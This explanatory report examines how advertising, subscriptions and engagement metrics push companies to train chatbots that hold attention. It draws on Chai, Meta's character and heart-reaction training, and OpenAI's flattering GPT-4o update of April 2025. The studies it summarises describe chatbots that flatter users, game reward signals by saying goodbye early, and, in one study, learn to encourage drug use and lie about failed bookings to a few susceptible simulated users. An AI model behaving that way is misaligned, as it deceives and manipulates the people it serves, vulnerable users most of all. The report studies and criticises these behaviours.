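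Advertising makes heavy users more attractive, provided the ads earn more than the replies cost. Sherwood News notes that platforms earn more from ads when people spend more time on them, though this is truer of a video feed than of ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's help page for advertisers, ad buyers can pay for views or clicks, and the system considers the conversation's topic and the user's intent. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) describes the sale as a second-price auction weighted by relevance. The winner pays roughly what it took to beat the runner-up, so an ad slot is worth more when several advertisers want the same user.

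A two-minute search for running shoes could therefore earn OpenAI more money than a two-hour conversation about loneliness. Advertising on these terms rewards a company when people use its product to decide what to buy. It gives the company less reason to keep a lonely person talking, though someone who uses ChatGPT for everything will also use it to shop. In countries where OpenAI allows it, and depending on the user's settings, OpenAI can also choose ads based on a person's wider use of ChatGPT, so it has some reason to welcome personal disclosures of every kind.

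Apps profit from impulse more directly through in-app purchases than through subscriptions or ads. A companion app that sells extra messages, pictures or gifts for a character earns most by offering them when the user least wants to stop, for example by letting the free messages run out in the middle of a love scene. The user then decides in seconds, without the month a subscriber has to reconsider before the next payment. In Kleinberg and colleagues' terms, this leaves much of the decision to the impulsive self.

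A company funded by investors can benefit from use that earns it nothing. *People want to use a lot of AI*, in Tom's Guide, cites a Financial Times source who said that about 5% of ChatGPT's users paid for it at the start of 2026 and supplied around 70% of OpenAI's revenue. The other 95% cost money to serve and brought in almost nothing directly, but they were still valuable as evidence of growth, as possible subscribers and as a future audience for ads. A company therefore has reason to raise its count of daily or weekly users even when each extra conversation loses money, which can weaken the incentive to limit use that a flat subscription would otherwise create.

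Microsoft and Google sell ads in some of their AI products, while Anthropic has promised to keep ads out of conversations with Claude. If advertising changes how a chatbot behaves, the behavior of ChatGPT and Claude should diverge over the next few years, though they differ in so many other ways that the comparison will be rough.

### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026, at first to adults in the United States on the free plan or the $8-a-month Go plan. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, by 21 October the company had opened its ad system to advertisers in 89 countries, and more than 100,000 had used it. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* gives the number of countries as 83 and reports that there were 20,000 advertisers in late August.

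Revenue has grown almost as quickly. At the end of August, OpenAI announced in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) that ads were earning at a rate of $1 billion a year. In early December its finance chief, Sarah Friar, put the rate at $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after the Cyber Monday sales, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). The $2 billion figure is the better guide, because such rates project a short period's revenue over a full year and advertisers spend unusually heavily around Cyber Monday.

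Even $2 billion is only about 6% of the $35 billion that OpenAI expects to earn in 2026. Spread over ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, it comes to about $1.70 each per year, compared with $96 from an American on the Go plan. Ads are therefore unlikely to dominate OpenAI's decisions yet, but the company could earn much more from them. It could do so without increasing engagement, by charging more for each ad or showing more ads in each conversation, or it could get people to have more conversations.

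OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT*, published in January 2026, lists five principles, including promises that ads will not influence answers and that advertisers will not see conversations. The principle on long-term value begins: "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT."

The promise covers time, but not the number of days on which a person returns, which OpenAI tracks and regards as a sign of usefulness. OpenAI could keep the promise and still choose whichever version of ChatGPT brought people back most often. The promise about answers would not prevent this either. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), one system picks the ads and another writes the replies. That makes it harder for a shoe company to influence advice about shoes, but it would not stop OpenAI from training ChatGPT to be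 more habit-forming in general.

Several critics expect the promise to be broken. A January column in Advisor Perspectives (2026) argued that the pledge about time would be harder to keep than the pledges about ads and personal data. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something* (2026) argued that AI companies were copying social media's business of selling attention.

Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who had helped shape how OpenAI built and priced its models, resigned the week the ads began. She explained why in a New York Times essay, which DT Next republished. She does not think ads are immoral, and she expected the first ones to follow OpenAI's rules. She feared that later ones would not, because the company was building a business with "strong incentives to override its own rules". She pointed to Facebook, which promised users control over their data and a vote on its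 policies, then dropped the votes and weakened that control as its advertising grew.

Hitzig also suggested that the erosion might already have begun. She cited reports that OpenAI was optimising for daily active users, and inferred, without claiming to have seen it, that the company was probably doing so by making the model more flattering. If the reports are right, the pressure to raise usage came before the ads, and removing the ads would not remove it.

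Events since February don't settle whether Hitzig was right. OpenAI reported in March that the ads had not affected its measures of users' trust and that few people dismissed them. Neither result shows whether people were spending longer in ChatGPT or coming back more often. OpenAI changed its advertising rules four times between March and August, when it began to accept some health and finance ads, as Southern (2026) reports in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*. In January it had said that no ads would appear near conversations about health during the first test. OpenAI could accept a health company's ad without showing it to someone who is discussing an illness, and in October it said that its safeguards help keep ads away from emotionally vulnerable moments (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT*, 2026). But OpenAI can change these rules itself, and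 Hitzig wanted a binding structure with independent oversight instead of "a blog post of principles".

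## How usage data trains a chatbot to hold attention

Retention and session length measure what users do, so a company that wants to raise them has to work out which chatbot replies make people stay. Chai Research, which makes the companion app Chai, explained its method in 2023, and Meta described two more elaborate methods in 2025 and 2026. Their papers are the most direct public evidence for the critics' second premise, that usage figures shape what a chatbot does.

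### Chai's reply-counting method

Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, wanted Chai's users to talk for longer and come back more often. They measured the length of a session by the number of messages the user sent:

Mean conversation length = total user messages / number of sessions

This average describes whole conversations, but a chatbot writes one reply at a time. Irvine and colleagues therefore gave every reply a label of its own. If a user sends *N* messages in a conversation, the chatbot's reply to message number *i* gets the label *y*:

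*y* = 1 if *N* − *i* ≥ *K*, and 0 otherwise

Here *K* is the number of further messages the user must send for a reply to count as engaging. When *K* is 1, a reply is labelled 1 if the user writes back and 0 if not. In a chat with ten replies, the first nine get a 1 and the last gets a 0. Software can label millions of replies this way without anyone reading them, but the label doesn't record why the user left, so the last reply gets a 0 whether it solved the user's problem or bored them.

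They then used the labels to train a reward model, which is a model that scores a chatbot's replies:

*R*(reply) = probability that *y* = 1, given the reply and the conversation so far

The chatbot itself stayed the same. It was a version of GPT-J, an open language model, tuned on novels because ordinary dialogue had made it bland. At each turn it generated four replies, and the user saw only the one that the reward model scored highest, a method called best-of-N sampling.

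Picking the best of four replies can change a chatbot's manner a great deal. Suppose that one in ten of its replies contains a hook, such as a character hinting at a secret, and that the reward model always scores replies with hooks highest. All four candidates lack a hook with probability 0.9⁴, or about 66%, so users see one in about 34% of turns instead of 10%. With 16 candidates, they would see one in 81% of turns. In Chai's tests, going from four candidates to 16 lengthened conversations by a further 14%. But it also quadrupled the computing cost, and a delay of one second shortened conversations by 3%, so the company stayed with four.

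Irvine and colleagues report that their approach made conversations up to 70% longer and raised day-30 retention by more than 30%. These gains are relative, so if 10% of new users would otherwise have still been using the chatbot on day 30, a 30% gain makes it 13%. The retention figure comes from a separate month-long A/B test on new users, which compared three reward models with no reward model. One of the three predicted "retries", meaning requests for a different reply.

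| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Day-30 retention |
|---|---|---|
| The user writes back | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a retry | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward model that lengthened conversations most raised retention least. Avoiding replies that people rejected raised retention twice as much but barely lengthened conversations. Each retention figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points, so the difference between 25% and 30% could be chance, and adding the write-back label may have contributed little. These results support the companies' claim that people return to a chatbot because they like its replies, but they are not evidence that the replies are good for people.

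Chai no longer waits a month for such results. The company told Latent Space, a technology podcast, that its team of about five researchers now ranks 20 to 50 models a day by how engaging or entertaining users find them. Chai's *Applied Research* page still lists reward models and the rejection of low-scoring replies among its methods, and attributes higher engagement and revenue to better AI. Faster tests let the company try many more models, but they may also favour models that do well within hours. In the 2023 test, such early results were a poor guide to whether users would still be using the app a month later.

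### What a reply-counting label rewards

Chai's paper reports how long people talked but not what the chosen replies were like. Pang, Roller and colleagues studied this in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023), using 3.1 million replies by BlenderBot, a research chatbot from Meta. They generated 20 candidate replies for each turn, used various rules to choose one, and had a language model classify the chosen replies. Its classifications matched the researchers' own more than 90% of the time.

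| How they chose the reply | Seeks information | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbot, no choosing | 32.5% | 17% | 9% |
| The most probable candidate | 43% | 16% | 7% |
| The user is likely to write back | 47.5% | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| The user is likely to answer joyfully, in five words or more | 49% | 8.5% | 6% |

Choosing replies that people would answer made the chatbot more provocative, perhaps because people find it hard not to answer an insult or an outrageous opinion. Human judges liked these replies no better than the original chatbot's. They clearly preferred the replies chosen for joy, which were controversial half as often as the original's. The rise in questions is weaker evidence against the write-back label, because most of the increase also appeared when Pang and colleagues chose the most probable candidate.

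On a companion app, a reward model trained on labels based on conversation length might learn to favor romance. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) is a study of chat logs from people who included some very heavy users, with tens of thousands of messages each. Conversations went on more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, and more than 50% longer after the chatbot misrepresented its own sentience. The romantic messages, which could come from either side, may not have caused the extra length, since someone who is already attached to a chatbot will both flirt more and talk longer. But a reward model can still learn to score declarations of love highly if they tend to precede long conversations in its training data.

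### Meta's training on "Love" reactions

Meta trained its general assistant, Meta AI, on approval instead of conversation length. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta used the "Love" reaction, a heart emoji that people attach to about one reply in a thousand. Meta chose it partly because it correlated with retention. New users whose share of hearted replies on the first day was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of being active in the second week. For a thumbs-up, the figure was 5%. People who already like a chatbot probably give more hearts and stay longer, so hearts may not predict how a change to the chatbot would affect retention.

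The researchers trained a reward model on a million replies to estimate how likely a reply was to get a heart. They then used it in reinforcement learning, in which the chatbot writes replies, reward models score them, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. The system again picked the best of four replies, but it used the chosen replies to update the chatbot, so the effect could build up. In the hook example, a chatbot that learned to imitate its best-of-four replies perfectly would write hooks 34% of the time after one round and 81% after two. Han and colleagues limited this effect by penalising the model for drifting from its starting point and by also rewarding helpfulness and safety.

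Researchers tested three versions of a chatbot on real users, with at least a million prompts for each. Training gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 in all three, and only the weight given to hearts differed.

| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Love reactions per million replies | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
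| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

At the highest weight, hearts rose by 28%, while the helpfulness score, which comes from a reward model trained on experts' judgements, fell by 16%. At the lower weight, hearts rose by about 10% and helpfulness fell by about 4%, which Han and colleagues considered a healthy balance. The replies became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, but hardly changed in length. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The reward model for hearts was also poor at telling true answers from false ones, so training on it alone would have rewarded warmth much more reliably than accuracy.

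The increase in goodbyes is an example of reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what its designers wanted. People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one. The most heavily trained version said goodbye too early, and answered one user's gibberish with a string of farewells. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

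In this test, training on user feedback led to fewer follow-up questions, although critics often cite endless follow-up questions as a sign of engagement optimisation. "User feedback" covers signals that favour conflicting behaviours, so the result depends on which signal a company chooses. The test results cover only reactions, so it is unclear whether people used Meta AI more afterwards or felt any better.

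### Meta's characters and the engagement goal

Meta's work on social characters aimed at engagement openly. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 versions of a model for the AI characters that people create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They measured two kinds of engagement over a week:

Breadth = average share of days on which each person used the product

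Depth = total engagement / number of people who used it at all

Suppose an app has four users. In one week, two never open it, one uses it on three days and sends 10 messages, and the last uses it every day and sends 90. Breadth is 10 days out of a possible 28, or 36%. Depth, measured in messages, is an average of 50 per active user. If the heaviest user sent 130 messages instead, depth would rise by 40% even though nobody else had changed. A gain in depth can therefore come from the people whose use is most likely to worry critics. Nie and colleagues don't break their results down by how much people used the characters.

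Each new version went through the same cycle:

1. Meta collected recent conversations and removed those that failed privacy or safety filters. It limited any one character to 3% of the sample and included long conversations, partly to serve what the researchers call "power user retention".
2. Paid annotators compared pairs of replies and chose the more engaging one. A reward model learned to give each reply a score *r*, so that the probability of reply A beating reply B was 1/(1 + e^(−(*r*A − *r*B))). A reply that scores one point higher should win about 73% of the time.
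3. Other models predicted what users would do, such as writing back within ten minutes or giving a thumbs-up.
4. Meta used these scores to select good replies as training examples, then applied reinforcement learning using the reward model based on annotators' choices.
5. The new version went to randomly chosen users for a seven-day A/B test, usually with 10% of traffic, while an equal group kept the current version.

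The researchers tried using the predictions of user behaviour as a direct reward but decided against it. Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, when the chatbot was thanking or flattering them, so the model would have learned to flatter. OpenAI had run into the same problem with ChatGPT. People also rarely rewarded a clarifying question, even when it led to a better answer. Meta therefore used these signals only to help select training examples. This guarded against the crudest forms of flattery, but annotators were still instructed to pick the more engaging reply.

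The A/B tests after the public launch in July 2024 gave the following results. The "win rate" is how often the reward model scored the new version's reply higher than the previous version's. It is given first for users' conversations and then for conversations that Meta's staff and contractors had with the characters.

| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate (users) | Win rate (internal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
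| V8 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| V9 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| V10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| V11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| V12 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| V13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| V14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| V15 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Nie and colleagues count seven of the eight versions as gains on both measures, but by their own figures only six were, and some of the smaller changes could be due to chance. The process still clearly worked. If every gain had lasted and built on the one before, breadth would have risen by about 20% and depth by about 75%. The lasting effect was probably smaller, because a week-long test also picks up people's curiosity about something new.

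Some of the gains came from features other than conversation. Letting users ask a character for pictures raised breadth by 1.7%. In V10, characters began to send pictures without being asked. The researchers call this the main reason for that version's further gain.

Training also had several side effects. V7 scored 66.6% on a coding test, compared with 86% for the Llama model it started from, and 50.5% on a hard mathematics test, compared with 68%. But the share of replies in which characters broke their creators' instructions fell from 26.6% in V2 to 5.8% by V8, and needless refusals fell from about 20% to 15% by V15. When the team picked difficult training examples by their low average scores, role-play and romantic conversations appeared about four times as often as they should have, because the reward model scored long chats lower, so the team switched to a different measure of difficulty.

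### When a higher score stops meaning more engagement

V12 had the highest win rate in users' conversations, but it left breadth unchanged and reduced depth by 2.9%, just over the margin of error. Researchers call this over-optimisation of a proxy (a measure that stands in for what they really want). *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimisation as the range in which raising the proxy lowers the true reward.

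*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) reports experiments in which researchers optimised a chatbot against one reward model and used another to supply the "true" score. As the chatbot moved further from its starting point, the true score rose and then fell, under both best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning. A penalty on this drift, like the one in Meta's heart experiment, did not measurably improve the true score for a given amount of drift.

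After V12, Nie and colleagues decided that win rates should stay below 65%, and ideally near 60%. They write that later versions kept to this, but V14 reached 68.1% and was one of the most successful versions. V11 had also exceeded 65% and done well. The gap between a version's two win rates was a better warning sign. It was 27 points for V12, 11 for V14 and three for V11. V12 had evidently learned what scored well with the reward model in users' conversations without becoming more engaging in general.

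The remedy protects Meta against a reward model that no longer predicts engagement, but it does not check whether more engagement is good for users. Although the researchers mention well-being as one purpose of the characters, they report no measure of it, or of sleep, loneliness, dependence or time with other people. Seven days would also be too short to see most such effects.

Meta also used classifiers to check characters when users created or changed them, and to block unsafe messages from either side during chats. People reviewed uncertain cases and reported characters, and every new model had to pass automated tests and a review by testers who tried to make it misbehave. The paper gives rates for needless refusals but not for unsafe replies, so readers can't tell whether safety declined as engagement rose.

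Meta is not unusual in leaving out well-being. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for language models that optimise for well-being, argues that companies mostly train on judgements from a single session because these are easy to collect, while longer-term outcomes are rarely measured and hard to turn into a training signal. As a result, training favours replies that make someone feel supported now, even when they serve the person worse later.

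The same training methods can serve other goals. In *Enhancing User Engagement in Socially-Driven Dialogue through Interactive LLM Alignments*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) trained an emotional-support chatbot based on whether a simulated help-seeker still had negative thoughts and feelings at the end of the conversation. They called this engagement too, though it is a closer measure of benefit than a message count. But the simulation can't show whether a real person would feel better the next week.

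### Learning to manipulate a few users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that averages can also hide harm to a small group. They started with a small Llama model that already had safety training. Other language models played its users and rated its replies with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. After each round of ratings, they trained the model to give more replies like the approved ones and fewer like the rejected ones.

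The simulated users asked for help with personal problems, bookings, decisions about harmful acts, and political questions. When all of them gave ratings that the chatbot could exploit, it began to behave harmfully within a few rounds. It encouraged users to take drugs when they said they wanted to, and told users that failed bookings had gone through.

The researchers then made the therapy-style conversations more realistic by having only 2% of users reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions and encouraged their harmful wishes, while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. To see why training leads to this behaviour, suppose sound advice gets a thumbs-up half the time from everyone, while harmful encouragement gets one 90% of the time from the susceptible 2% and 10% of the time from the rest.

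| What the chatbot does | Overall approval |
|---|---|
| Gives everyone sound advice | 50% |
| Encourages everyone's harmful wishes | 11.6% |
| Encourages only the susceptible 2% | 50.8% |

Training pushes the chatbot towards targeting the 2% because that gives the highest score. A company watching the overall figure would see approval rise by less than one point. On a service with a million users, this targeting could mean harmful encouragement for 20,000 people.

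Standard tests for flattery and toxic language did not detect the change in the version that targeted 2% of users, because the tests rarely contained the cues that triggered it. Adding safety examples to the training data improved the model's scores on the standard tests but did little to stop the harmful behaviour, even when those examples made up 75% of the data. Using another language model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings. In the booking conversations, though, the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and began to talk people out of their trips, such as by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

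The users in these experiments were simulated, and the researchers wrote the susceptible ones to be gullible or overdependent. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some situations were also artificial. But the targeting persisted when the researchers removed explicit mentions of gullibility from the user descriptions, and harmful behaviour also emerged in larger models from another family. The experiments show that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but not that any company's chatbot has learned it. Meta relies on paid annotators for its characters, which should reduce the risk because a chatbot usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its reply and cannot adapt to that person's weaknesses.

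Later work found a similar trade-off outside private conversation. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to win the approval of simulated audiences. The models' social-media posts gained 7.5% more engagement but contained 188.6% more disinformation, and harmful behaviour appeared even when the models were instructed to stay truthful. The increase in disinformation may be from a low base. The posts also had to win over a crowd, so the experiment is weak evidence of what would hold one lonely user's attention.

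### Training, selecting and instructing

A company can raise engagement without training a chatbot on engagement data, by building several versions for other reasons and keeping the one that users engage with most in an A/B test. In a customer story published by Statsig, which sells the testing software, a data scientist at Character.AI described such experiments as "the tiebreaker" for choosing models. The company's criteria in the story include both safety and engagement, but the story has no example of a model that did better on one and worse on the other.

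Selection can have much the same effect as training if a company tests enough versions. Suppose that one candidate model in ten is clingy and that clingy models always win. With 20 candidates, there is an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) that at least one is clingy, and so that a clingy model is selected. Chai tests at least that many models every day. Meta's character team used both methods, training models to be engaging and then comparing them by A/B test.

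Companies can also put the goal of holding attention into a character's instructions, the text a model reads before each conversation, as xAI did with Ani. This is quick and cheap, and the company can reverse it by editing the text. How well it works depends on the model. *CogManip* (2026) gave two models goals such as keeping the conversation going or making the user more dependent. DeepSeek-V3.2 turned to emotional pressure, while GPT-5.4's overall manipulation score hardly changed. A well-trained model may therefore resist a manipulative instruction, but a company that also controls the training could weaken that resistance.

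Chatbot behavior chosen through A/B tests can be harder to explain than behavior that comes from instructions or training rewards. Instructions state the goal in plain language, and training code specifies which signal earned a reward. An A/B test may leave only a chart showing that one version kept more users, with no record of which of the chatbot's habits made them stay.

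## Flattery and the ChatGPT update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that had won an A/B test, and users quickly noticed that it flattered them. The decision to release it is unusually well documented, because OpenAI published two accounts of the mistake and more than 40 current and former employees spoke to the New York Times.

### What counts as sycophancy

Anthropic describes sycophancy as telling people what they want to hear. It concerns the content of a reply, whereas warmth and politeness concern the tone. A chatbot can gently tell a novelist that her plot doesn't work, or tell her in formal prose that it is a masterpiece. Praise is justified if the chatbot would have given the same verdict to a user who was hoping for a different one.

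Some replies are hard to classify as sympathetic or sycophantic. Suppose a man writes that he skipped his sister's wedding after a quarrel, and asks whether that was understandable. "It makes sense that you were hurt" is sympathetic and probably true. "You did the right thing" is sycophantic, because the chatbot has only his side of the story. "It sounds as if you needed to protect yourself" is borderline. It reads as sympathy, but it implies that his sister treated him badly, and he may not have given any reason to think so.

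A sycophantic reply can contradict the user. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, by Myra Cheng and colleagues, gives the example of someone who writes "I think I did something wrong" and is told that they did nothing wrong. The chatbot disagrees with them but gives them the reassurance they were probably looking for.

Warmth and sycophancy are different, but they tend to occur together. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye et al., 2026) cites research in which training language models to be warm made them considerably more sycophantic, especially when users revealed that they were vulnerable. A company can therefore make its chatbot flatter users when it only meant to make it friendly.

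### How the update reached users

In early 2025 most people using ChatGPT were on GPT-4o, which OpenAI had launched in May 2024 and updated several times. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), describes how the company chose the next update. By April, the share of users who returned each day or week had become an important measure for the team under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT. Engineers built many candidate versions, picked the handful that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety, and gave those to some users in an A/B test. According to four employees, users preferred the replies of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily.

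HH still had to pass what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to a model and judge its manner. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt off because it pushed too hard to prolong conversations and praised users extravagantly. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem of sycophancy.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a milder version, in which testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy in their hands-on testing, although some were worried about the change in tone and felt the model was "slightly off". Both accounts could be true if the team discussed sycophancy on Slack but never recorded it in the formal review. They agree that managers knew some testers had misgivings and launched HH anyway because users in the A/B test had liked it. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release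 process, though its rival Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained at once. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user wrote that the chatbot was calling people brilliant, visionary and even divine. When someone mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began to restore an earlier version, which took about a day.

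OpenAI restored GG, a version from late March that was also too flattering. Sam Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying", and GG was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not want to restore an older version because it would have lost GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published that week, OpenAI told users only that they now had an earlier version "with more balanced behavior".

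### What had gone wrong in training

After investigating, OpenAI concluded that it had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. ChatGPT's training combines several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. The April update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

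A small change of weight can have a large effect. Suppose that the main signal scores a candid reply at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.6, while users' ratings score them at 0.5 and 0.9. The total is a weighted average of the two, and training favours whichever reply has the higher total. (All the numbers are invented.)

| Weight on users' ratings | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.725 | 0.675 |
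| 0.30 | 0.710 | 0.690 |
| 0.35 | 0.695 | 0.705 |

Two changes that each raised the weight by 0.05 would look harmless if engineers tested them separately, but together they would make flattery the winning strategy. OpenAI similarly said that several changes had each looked beneficial alone. These included improvements to ChatGPT's memory and its use of recent data, and OpenAI had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases.

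OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the A/B test results looked good. It also promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction when using feedback from users.

### The "Code Orange" memo

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less likely to validate whatever users told it. Some users found it cold. In October Turley declared a "Code Orange" to all staff. According to four employees who could see the message, he wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. The goals in an attached memo included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

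The memo is unusually direct evidence for the critics' second premise, that usage figures shape what a chatbot does. It set a target for daily use, and the message that introduced it blamed disappointing use partly on the chatbot's manner. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report no instruction in the memo to bring the flattery back, and a company can try to reach such a target with faster answers or new features. That month Altman also announced that ChatGPT could be more like a friend again because, he said, OpenAI had dealt with the serious mental-health problems. Users could soon choose a personality such as "candid", "quirky" or "friendly". OpenAI's spokesperson called the company's aim "healthy engagement".

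### What the April update proves

The choice of HH supports the second premise more firmly than the memo does, because OpenAI let the return rate, among other results, outweigh a specific objection to the chatbot's behaviour. It does not prove that flattery brought people back. HH differed from the older model in several ways, and better memory alone might have made it more useful. OpenAI has not published how far ahead HH was, or tested the same update with the flattery removed.

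The training fault also came from thumbs-up ratings, which measure satisfaction rather than time spent or return visits. OpenAI could have made the same mistake even if it had never counted daily users. The daily count mattered later, when the company had to choose between its testers' judgment and its A/B test results.

Public pressure evidently worked against flattery that was conspicuous enough to be embarrassing, and much less well against the milder kind. OpenAI withdrew HH within four days even though the update had raised its usage figures, and defenders of the companies can argue that competition should keep flattery in check if users hate it that much. But the people in the A/B test had liked the same model. The complaints came from OpenAI's most vocal users, who may not have been typical and who were seeing each other's screenshots. An extravagant compliment can be pleasant until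 you learn that the soggy cereal cafe got one too. GG had been the default for about a month before HH without provoking a withdrawal, and OpenAI was willing to restore it.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and users protested so strongly that Altman restored it for paying customers within days. OpenAI (2026) later said that some subscribers had wanted more time to adapt their work, such as brainstorming for creative projects, and had preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth". It said it had used their feedback to shape GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which had controls for warmth and enthusiasm. It retired GPT-4o for good on 13 February 2026, when only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

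That percentage makes the group look smaller than it was. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, converted it to about 100,000 people by assuming 100 million daily users, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries put ChatGPT's daily audience in the hundreds of millions. Only paying customers, about 5% of users at the time, could choose GPT-4o. If OpenAI's figure was a share of all users, roughly one paying customer in 50 was picking the old model every day.

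Some of them were distraught. Thousands of messages about GPT-4o appeared in the live chat during a podcast interview with Altman. Others tried to rebuild the model at home through OpenAI's API, the service that lets programmers use its models directly. A psychologist told Quiroz-Gutierrez that people who had relied on GPT-4o for support could grieve for it as they would for a friend, but that socially isolated people might benefit from practising conversation with a friendly chatbot.

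The campaign to save GPT-4o has continued since the model was removed from ChatGPT. In October 2026, a supporter proposed that OpenAI publish GPT-4o's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) so that others could run it, according to the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026). OpenAI was then about to shut down the oldest API version, which dated from the model's launch. It plans to close the remaining general-purpose API versions on 14 January 2027.

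VentureBeat reported one critic's argument that the campaign was evidence against GPT-4o, because the model had catered to people's preferences so well that they fought its retirement. But people also campaign to save good products. In *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*, Blake (2026) found users mourning another model in November, nine months after GPT-4o left ChatGPT, and complaining that its replacement, GPT-6.2, was worse. People may get attached to whichever model they are used to. GPT-4o's defenders said they wanted its warmth, but its warmth and flattery came in the same replies, so their loyalty cannot show which of the two they missed.

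### Experiments on flattering advice

Researchers can separate agreement from other qualities by randomly assigning people to different chatbots. Before running such an experiment, Cheng and colleagues measured how common sycophancy was in 11 models. On general requests for advice, the models endorsed what the user had done 47% more often than human advisers did. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. In every case, readers had decided that the poster was in the wrong. The models took the poster's side 51% of the time, but choosing at random between the two possible verdicts would have given about the same result. Without posts where readers had sided with the poster, the test can't distinguish leniency from poor judgement.

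Their two experiments provide better evidence. In one, 804 people read about someone else's conflict, imagined themselves in it, and saw a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows the difference a sycophantic chatbot made.

| | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
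| Belief that they were in the right (1–7 scale) | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict (1–7 scale) | −1.45 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the replies | +9% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using the chatbot again | +13% | +13% |

The researchers also varied whether the replies in the imagined conflicts sounded like a close friend or a machine. The friendlier tone did not change people's judgement of who was right, which suggests that the agreement mattered more than the warmth. Participants called the sycophantic chatbot "objective" or "fair" about as often as the non-sycophantic one. The testers in April may have liked HH partly because people don't mind flattery if they take it for an honest opinion.

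In the live experiment, however, Cheng and colleagues instructed the other chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The differences therefore combine the effects of being flattered and being scolded. Some people may have preferred the sycophantic chatbot simply because the alternative was unpleasant.

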